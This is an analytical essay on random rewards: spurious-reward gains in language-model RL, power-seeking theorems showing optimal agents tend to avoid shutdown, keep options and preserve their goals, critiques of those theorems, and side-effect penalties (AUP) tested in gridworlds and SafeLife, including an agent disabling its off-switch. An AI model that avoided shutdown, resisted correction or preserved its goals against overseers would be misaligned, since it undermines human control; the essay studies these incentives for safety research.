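A simpler possibility is that the untrained model's score was lower than it should have been. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with official results and standardised tests. In most of the papers the starting scores were far too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. They suspect that much of the training taught models to cope with the test's format, and that a better prompt or different settings could have had the same effect without changing any weights.

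Shao and colleagues measured their gains from a score of 49.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but other evaluations put that model at about 64%. Measured from 64%, random rewards would have added about 7 points instead of 21. This may understate the gain, since better test conditions could raise the trained model's score too. A fair comparison would test both models in the same way, each with its best prompt.

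The model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that giving the untrained model meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised its score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without its official chat template, the standard formatting around each question. Training mostly just raised its score to the level it could already reach without the template.

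### What would happen with a new model and a new test?

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | A new model gains if | On a fresh test, the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping strengthens habits | Its most common habits lead to correct answers | Remains if the same habits help |
| Memorised test questions | It saw the test during its original training | Disappears |
| Model strength | It already gets most training questions right | Remains if the model is also strong on that test |
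| Understated starting score | The original prompt or settings suited it badly | Remains until someone tests the untrained model properly |

The small gains on the 2025 AIME fit the memory explanation best, though that test is also harder and has only 30 questions. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a slight improvement, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Neither clipping nor memory explains why the placeholder prompt raised the score without any training. Much of the 21.4-point gain was therefore probably performance the model could already reach with a different prompt, some of it from memory. It is less clear how the random rewards brought out that performance.

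The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of unreliable rewards and leaves the mechanism open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It measures the information left in a noisy reward by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers not rewarded).

Assigning rewards by a fair coin flip gives J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model should learn nothing. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but it did not learn when half were reversed. The review nevertheless treats it as agreed in the debate over random rewards that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh what J predicts, and that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

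### Noise rewards as a control

An improvement under a random objective may therefore be evidence only about the learner, not its environment. We can test this by repeating the training with a noise reward and keeping everything else the same. Shao and colleagues recommend such runs as diagnostic controls, similar to the randomly initialised models used as baselines in interpretability.

This control showed no gain in Mahankali and colleagues' Atari experiments, so the benefit of their random rewards depended on the rewards' connection to the game's states. On MATH-500, rewards assigned by coin flip produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, so only the remaining 7.7 points can count as evidence that the model learned from the answer key.

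One control run is not enough when the same noise can raise a score in one run and lower it in the next. The review recommends testing more than one family of models, reporting the variation between runs, and using questions written after the models' training data. It also recommends a second control that rewards only the format of an answer. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so most research has had little protection against results peculiar to that family.

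## Why do most randomly drawn goals favour keeping options open?

In the language-model experiments, random rewards mostly brought out habits and memories the learner already had. An agent that always finds the best policy has none, so if such agents behave alike under many different random goals, the reason must lie in the environment.

Suppose an agent can settle in any of k end states. Each has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the best. Let M be the best of the k rewards, and draw one more reward in the same way. The new draw falls below M with probability M, so the average of M is the probability that the new draw is not the best of all k + 1. Each of the k + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so

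E[M] = k/(k + 1).

If each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one end state gets 0.50 on average. An agent that can pick the best of two gets 0.67, and one that can pick the best of ten gets 0.91. Under a fixed policy, a random reward has the same expected value in every state. When the agent can choose its actions to suit the reward, its average attainable utility measures how many options a state leaves it.

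If one door leads to k end states and another leads to only one, the end state with the highest reward is behind the first door with probability k/(k + 1). This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as all the rewards are drawn from it independently.

### Power as an average over goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This claim is known as *instrumental convergence*. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of it precise by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

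POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a random reward function, V*(s) is its attainable utility in s, and the average runs over all draws of R. (Penalties on side effects also use attainable utility.) The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the remaining discounted sum into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

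With independent uniform rewards, a state that the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a power of 0.5. If the agent can stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 0.67. If it must leave the other state after one step, the power falls to 0.59 at γ = 0.9. In the three-cell corridor, the wall lowers the power of cell C from 0.74 to 0.5.

These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds for every distribution.

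### Counting goals by swapping rewards

They start from any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose an agent at a fork can switch itself off for good or go through a door into a workshop. In the workshop, it can stay forever or go on to a garden and stay there. With the rewards 10, 6 and 0 and γ = 0.9, there are six cases:

| Reward for off | Reward for workshop | Reward for garden | Value of switching off | Value of the door | Better choice |
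| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 60 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 100 | 54 | Off |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 | Door |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 | Door |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 100 | Door |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 96 | Door |

The door is better in four of the six cases, and it is better in at least as many cases as switching off whatever the rewards and the discount factor. If switching off is better in some case, exchanging the rewards of the off state and the workshop makes the door better, because the agent can now stay in the workshop and get exactly what it would have got by switching off before the exchange. This turns the first row into the third and the second into the fifth. Different cases always turn into different cases, so each case that favours switching off is matched by its own case that favours the door.

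The extra cases come from the garden. With γ = 0.5, the agent discounts later rewards too heavily to cross the workshop for the garden's reward in the fourth row, and the count is three to three.

The general theorem says that one action is optimal for at least as many reassigned reward functions as another if two conditions hold:

- The first action's options contain a copy of the second's. This means that exchanging some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available after the second action into one available after the first, with the same timing.
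- From the fork, the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking those actions.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal.

Whether most goals favour the door depends on when the rewards arrive. Suppose the agent cannot stay in the workshop and must pass through it to one of two gardens. No route through the door then gives the same reward at every step from the start, as the off state does. If we assign the rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0 to the four states in every possible way, with γ = 0.5, switching off is better in 14 of the 24 cases. With γ close to 1, the delay hardly matters and the door is better in 16.

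Turner and colleagues proved a version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Delays don't affect this average, so all that matters is which states the agent can stay in, or which cycles it can repeat, forever. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a permanent "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

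The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever on any one spot on the floor. It can still pass over that spot, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it can avoid staying shut down only by never shutting down.

Even for optimal agents, most random reward functions do not always favour the state with more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. Only a third of random reward functions favour the first action, because for the rest it is a detour.

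### What counts as an option?

The theorem counts states, so its result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that if real agents would do so, there is an easy way to make them safe, and if they would instead recognise that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

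The second of these seems right, because the formula k/(k + 1) requires independent rewards. If an agent gives the same reward to all k states in Dreamland, the best state is no better than the others, and its average reward stays at 0.5 however large k is. The benefit of extra states depends on how many differences between them the agent cares about, and a designer can't increase that number by adding states to a diagram. The same limit applies to the states behind the door. An agent that cares only about whether a certain vase is broken may have just two distinct options in a whole city.

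The count changes again if goals apply to whole histories instead of single states. Suppose the agent acts for ten more steps and, behind the door, can choose freely between the workshop and the garden at each step. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories behind the door, compared with one for switching off. If each history has an independent random value, the door is the better choice with probability 1,024/1,025.

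Suppose instead that switching off only disconnects the agent's motors, so that it still chooses "left" or "right" at each step, but without any effect. If the histories include these choices, each first move leads to 1,024 possible histories, and both moves are equally likely to be best. The preference for keeping options open has disappeared, although the physical environment is the same. The theorem therefore holds only if goals are about what happens in the world. If goals can reward any pattern in the agent's own choices, every behaviour is optimal for some goal.

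### Options, survival and power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow studied an agent with random desires about complete possible worlds, which can include its own choices. The desires for different worlds are independent and symmetric around the same average. If the agent has only one decision to make, it is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, however different their results.

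With three or more actions, random desires favour those with predictable results. Suppose the desirability of each world is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If an action leads to different worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has a standard deviation of

σ√(p₁² + p₂² + …).

If the utility of each result is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ for an action with one certain result and σ/2 for an action with four equally likely results. The uncertain action averages over good and bad results, so it is less likely to be the best of several actions, and also less likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities of choosing the three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

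Gallow agrees that, in a sequence of decisions, random desires favour choices that leave more choices for later. For example, an agent might see ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when it takes one. If the prizes have independent random values, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will probably let it go.

An agent with random desires also tends to favour keeping them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The three results are keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the agent values these independently, with the same distribution for each, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. This is the k/(k + 1) calculation again, with k = 2.

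But an agent may have to risk its survival to have more choices later. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play, since playing can lead to many further decisions. This result depends on the agent treating "safe after one round" and "safe after two rounds" as different outcomes with unrelated values. If it cared only about ending up alive or dead, it would be equally likely to play or not.

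Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying takes time and would probably fail. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds that an agent's incentive to avoid human override follows from premises about its persistence, without any assumption about how likely different goals are. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

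*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. An agent's position gives it a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it also lets the agent shift the probabilities in each of the other position's lotteries in any direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Extra money or computing power might come close to providing this advantage.

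Real choices usually open up some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no single scale of power can predict what most agents will do in such cases. The proof for four outcomes uses two positions. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's goals | Value of A | Value of B |
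| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Average over independent uniform values | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the one good outcome. Averaging attainable utility over uniform random goals gives both positions the same power, so we can't use it to predict which position an agent will choose unless we know what kind of goals the agent has.

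This matters less if an agent has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would then favour taking that power, unless doing so had serious drawbacks or the alternative was already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and takes time, Tarsney expects convergence to be much less predictive.

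Power over outcomes doesn't always come at others' expense. If everyone sharing a pizza will go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others.

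### Goals that come from training

Counting reassigned rewards treats them all as equally likely, but developers don't choose goals that way. Thorstad describes a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a robber, but that does not mean the person was nearly one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of ways to be a criminal without making the person any more likely to become one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

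Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked how much of the theorem still holds for trained agents. They considered all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both consistent with the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

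Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. Swapping those rewards leaves its training behaviour optimal, so the swapping argument still works in new situations. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but receives the reward for a state it can keep returning to repeatedly. If the agent can reach n such states and the discount factor γ is high enough, then for every reassigned goal that leads it to accept shutdown, at least n lead it to avoid shutdown.

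The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption of equal likelihood is the hardest to accept, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A trained agent would therefore probably value a new off switch much like the ones it met in training, and its response to shutdown would depend on what it learned about the earlier switches.

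Thorstad expects language models to generalise better than simple game-playing agents. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused. This suggests that training on human writing produces something very different from random goals, although a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do.

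An agent may also fail to optimise any reward. Krakovna and Kramar note Turner's 2022 argument that agents may not learn to pursue the reward used to train them. Training uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network could have some other goal or no stable goal.

Even an agent that pursues reward can only use the options it knows about. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the starting state has a power of 0.5 for an agent that acts at random, 0.75 for one that has found the three easy end states, and 0.83 for one that knows all five. The state on the right leads to three end states and the state on the left leads to two, but an agent that knows only the three easy ones has more options on the left.

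The theorem therefore supports a conclusion about environments. Where some choices are irreversible and lead to fewer distinct outcomes than others, optimal behaviour for most reassigned rewards avoids those choices. This holds without assuming that agents want power or fear death. To predict what a particular AI system will do, we would also have to know how likely its training is to produce each kind of goal, how well the system pursues its goal, and what it would have to give up to keep its options open.

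## Can an agent avoid side effects by protecting its ability to reach random goals?

When an agent permanently loses options, a randomly drawn goal often becomes harder to achieve. A designer might therefore prevent some kinds of damage by drawing a few random goals and penalising the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue them.

A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase standing on its shortest route. Breaking eggs is just as irreversible, but making an omelette requires it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) covers only side effects that would remain even if the agent followed the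 best policy for its reward function. These result from a reward function that leaves something out, such as the vase, rather than from poor execution.

Designers can usually describe the task, but they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on change as a rough substitute for such a list. The penalty can protect things people value without any information about their values because it relies on the assumption that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves.

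### The penalty

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is the method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested with random reward functions. The designer supplies a task reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for Rᵢ. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

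PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In the corridor with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for A, B and C, an agent starts in C and can build a wall that cuts it off from B. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing for one step and then going to B is worth 8.05. Building the wall and staying in C forever is worth 4, so the penalty is 4.05, or 50% of the scale. Moving to B immediately is worth 8.5, so the penalty is 0.45, or 6% of the scale. The penalty for building the wall is nine times the penalty for an ordinary step, although nobody told the agent that walls matter.

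Dividing by the scale is necessary because the size of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the Q-values ten times as large. The division also gives λ an upper limit in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale, their ratio is 1, and the goal is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that value is negative and the agent never finishes.

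Below that limit, the designer has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this among the method's weaknesses and proposes a version that adjusts λ during use and replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers.

The penalty compares acting with doing nothing at the same moment because other comparisons create bad incentives. If the agent were penalized for every difference from the starting state, it would have a reason to stop changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

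Penalizing differences from a world in which the agent had never acted causes another problem. Suppose an agent gets a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It is then penalized at every step because the vase is still whole, so it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Under AUP's step-by-step comparison, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it.

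AUP also penalises increases in attainable utility, even though a more capable agent could serve its designers better. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch when its designers are about to use it, because doing so would raise the agent's attainable utility for almost every goal.

A one-step comparison can still miss this, because if the agent could wait one step and then disable the switch, waiting looks almost as good as disabling it now. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250 (with γ = 0.996). They fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the Q-values at the end, when the agent that did nothing has already been switched off.

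### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed a measure that needs no random goals. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as the average of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps it takes. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching y. The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the one that doing nothing would have produced. It averages the losses in reachability over all states, counting gains as zero.

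An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability and attainable utility in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or to a place where the agent can still move it. The older measure failed whichever baseline it used, while the other two passed.

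Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary goal for each state and penalizes only losses in the ability to reach those goals. It requires computing the reachability of every state from every other. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds. An agent can instead use random goals to sample the same losses.

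### How many random goals are enough?

Suppose an agent can reach k options equally easily and values each according to an independent random reward. An action removes m of them. This lowers the attainable utility of a random goal only if the best option was among those removed, which has a probability of m/k. With γ = 1, this is also the relative reachability penalty for the action. The probability that at least one of n independent goals loses value is

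1 − (1 − m/k)ⁿ.

For k = 10 and rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Options lost | One goal | Five goals | Thirty goals | Fall in average attainable utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 96% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 45% |

These probabilities depend on the fraction of options lost. With five goals, the chance of detecting the loss of half the options is the same whether the world has ten options or a billion. Small losses are much harder to detect. If an action removes one option in a thousand, it takes about 693 goals to have an even chance of detecting the loss.

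The penalty can also register a loss but be too small to prevent it. The last column uses the formula k/(k + 1) for the average value of the best of k options. When one of ten options disappears, that average falls only from 0.909 to 0.900. With λ = 0.67, the penalty would be about 0.007. Reaching a goal worth 1 two steps sooner would gain the agent about 0.008 at γ = 0.996, so it would still take a shortcut that destroyed the option. More goals would make the penalty more reliable, but not larger on average, because the scale grows with the number of goals.

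### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect:

- In *Options*, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In *Damage*, the agent may bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In *Correction*, the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
- In *Offset*, the agent must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
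- In *Interference*, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task. The researchers deducted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. Each auxiliary reward function gave every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The default settings were 30 of these functions, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agents learned the auxiliary Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, taking random actions for the first 4,000.

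Most versions then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The model-free version had no such model and used the one-step comparison. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible outcome:

| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
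| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In Options and Damage, the side effect destroys possibilities, and every penalty prevented it. The penalties differed only in the other three environments, in ways that match the reasons for AUP's design. An agent without a penalty already passes Offset and Interference, which test only whether a penalty introduces new bad behaviour.

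The table doesn't show that random goals are better than counting states, because the agents also differed in other ways. The relative reachability agent penalised only decreases and compared its state with a world in which it had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's other design choices. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments partly support this, because both measures passed their sushi, vase and box tests when they used the step-by-step comparison.

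### Why were a few goals enough?

Turner and colleagues found that five random reward functions were enough for good results. They argue that if the optimal values of different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random reward functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". They conclude that optimal values are correlated across goals.

An auxiliary goal can help an agent avoid side effects without resembling a rule against them. It is enough that the harmful action would rule out the goal's best outcome. Suppose the agent could leave a crate in any of five equally accessible places, and pushing it into a corner rules out four of them. Each random goal then has a four in five chance of losing value, and the chance that five independent random goals all keep their value is only 1 in 3,125.

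If we fix two independently drawn reward functions and compare different states, their attainable utilities often rise and fall together, because both depend on which outcomes the environment's dynamics still let the agent reach. For any one state, the two utilities are independent, so knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Five hand-built environments, each with a deliberately serious side effect, provide good evidence of the correlation across states for large losses but little evidence for small ones.

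The number five is approximate too. Options was the most sensitive to having few auxiliary goals. In a later forum post, TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, put the number needed for consistent success there at more than five. (The names are the usernames of Turner and Neale Ratzlaff.)

The discount factor had the effect we would expect from the corridor. With a low γ, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent received a large penalty just for moving. Performance in Options was best at about γ = 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, because the Q-values then took more experience to learn.

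Turner's blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* raises the worry that the method might merely preserve access to states, in which case a world with a billion states might need very many random goals. The calculation above suggests that the size of the penalty is a bigger problem than the number of goals. If every state has an independent uniform reward, the best of half a billion states is almost exactly as good as the best of a billion. The penalty for destroying half of them would then be almost zero, unless discounting confined the agent to a few nearby states.

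### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced *SafeLife*, a test of side effects set in a much larger world based on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells, and then leaves through an exit.

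The agent gets no reward for green patterns and can easily destroy one by walking past it, because cells next to the agent neither appear nor die. To measure side effects, researchers compare the green cells at the end of an episode with those in a copy of the level that ran without the agent. The score is based on how far the green cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, so zero is perfect. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

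Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this world. They could not give each of billions of states its own random reward, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the Q-values. They used an *autoencoder* instead, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. The procedure was:

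1. Let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, and train an autoencoder to compress each screen into a single number.
2. Use that number as the auxiliary reward, and train a network for a million steps to predict its Q-values.
3. Freeze this network. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, train the agent on the game's reward minus λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

This version has only one auxiliary goal, looks only one step ahead and does not divide by a scale.

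They compared it with two standard algorithms without a penalty, PPO and DQN, and with two other penalties. One was AUP with a *random projection* as its auxiliary reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen. The other penalized every cell that differed from its starting value. The agents trained on sets of eight levels and were tested on the same levels, usually with five runs on each of four sets.

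In three of the tasks, the agent had to build patterns. These were an easy version, one with more green cells, and one with *spawners*, which produce yellow cells at random. In the fourth task it had to remove red cells. The results, compared with PPO, were:

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Random projection | Simple penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, easy | Higher | 28% of PPO's | Less reward than AUP, more side effects | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
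| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Same reward as AUP, 52% of PPO's side effects | Usually no reward |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% | No better than PPO | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

(One sentence in the paper also lists the random projection among the methods that failed with spawners, which contradicts the figures it gives.)

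The task with spawners is the most informative. In the other three, nothing changes unless the agent causes it, so a penalty on changed cells is nearly the same as the hidden measure of side effects. With spawners, new cells keep appearing, and the agent is penalized for them too. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that an agent with such a penalty would destroy the spawners rather than let them work.

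Another advantage of AUP over the simple penalty is that it penalizes reversible actions only lightly. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the attainable utility of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, this bound is 1 for one step and 8.8 for ten, compared with a maximum possible value of 33.3. The agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back later, whereas the simple penalty treats moving the crate like any other change.

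The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half its side effects, compared with 28% in the other runs. Turner and Ratzlaff also report large differences between sets of levels. They could not explain why AUP did so much better with spawners than on the seemingly easier task of removing red cells.

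### More goals made the results worse

In the gridworlds, agents with more random goals had caused fewer side effects. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

The set-up may explain why extra auxiliary rewards did not help, though not why they did harm. The experiment varied how many auxiliary rewards there were but kept the encoding at a single number. According to the paper, each auxiliary reward was then either that number or a positive multiple of it. Such rewards all have the same best policy, so the agent had several networks learning the same goal.

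The researchers also tried autoencoder encodings of 4, 16 and 64 numbers, using random weights to combine the numbers into a reward. Larger encodings usually led to more side effects. Their rewards were harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on less accurate Q-values. The detection formula assumes exact Q-values, which learned networks don't provide.

Even so, AUP's worst configuration had fewer side effects than PPO for every number of training levels. When every episode took place on a new level, a 16-number encoding reduced side effects considerably without reducing the reward. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

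### Autoencoder, randomness or dynamics?

With a one-number encoding, the single SafeLife reward is the encoder's output. Turner and colleagues describe it as randomly generated, but they don't draw a reward function at random. Chance affects the reward only through the network's starting weights and the screens the agent happened to see. Because the encoder learned from those screens, its reward depends on the environment, unlike the gridworld rewards. The reward is still an uninformed proxy for what the designers wanted, because nobody designed the encoder to single out green cells. But the encoder is trained to reconstruct the screen, so its output may well depend on large patterns, including green ones. Turner told a reader that he didn't understand the autoencoder well enough to predict which changes it would miss.

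The random projection is closer to a truly random goal, and its results were mixed. It removed 48% of PPO's side effects with spawners but none when the task was to remove red cells. This suggests that the encoder contributed something in most tasks, but other differences could have affected the comparison. The random projection used a λ of 0.001, while the encoder's λ rose to 0.1, and the two rewards may have had different scales.

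The encoder and the projection both give similar rewards to similar screens, which may matter more than where they came from. For instance, if a reward is a weighted sum over the screen, permanently losing a bright patch lowers the attainable utility by roughly that patch's contribution, however many other states the world has. Independent rewards for each state don't have this property. This could explain how one goal can be enough in a world with billions of states. If so, the result depended partly on the form of the reward.

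The penalty depends on the environment's dynamics because it comes entirely from the predicted consequences of actions. When a reader asked about a discount factor of zero, Turner replied that the penalty would vanish. The auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, so without future rewards every action has the same Q-value.

It is less clear that the agent has to consider how well it could *pursue* the auxiliary goal. In the LessWrong discussion of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the same reader suggested comparing the encoder's output for the next screen after acting and after doing nothing, without using Q-values, but doubted that this would work because damage in SafeLife often spreads only later. Another reader suggested letting the world run for a while before comparing. If either penalty worked as well as AUP, the benefit would come from predicting changes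 to the screen, and attainable utility would be unnecessary. Neither the paper nor the discussion reports a test of either penalty.

The results suggest that the penalty does more than discourage action, even though it never penalizes doing nothing. With spawners, AUP earned more reward than PPO in episodes that were 67% as long. If side effects were proportional to time, AUP would have caused 67% as many as PPO, but it caused 39% as many. In the building task with more green cells, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO even though its episodes were longer, at about 780 steps compared with 472.

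Wainwright and Eckersley had found that their simple penalty almost always reduced performance, yet AUP earned higher reward in two tasks. As an explanation, Turner and colleagues suggest that AUP's penalty may act as a shaping reward that speeds up learning. On the easy building task, AUP overtook PPO after 2.8 million steps, although it had spent the first 1.1 million preparing its penalty. The explanation is plausible because random rewards also helped agents learn some Atari games. A noise penalty of the same average size would help to separate a shaping effect from the information in the Q-values, but none of the SafeLife comparisons included one.

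## Which harms do random goals fail to register?

Some serious harms barely change how well an agent could pursue its auxiliary goals, so AUP hardly penalises them. Related methods can give an agent a reason to do harm, for example by stopping people from changing things.

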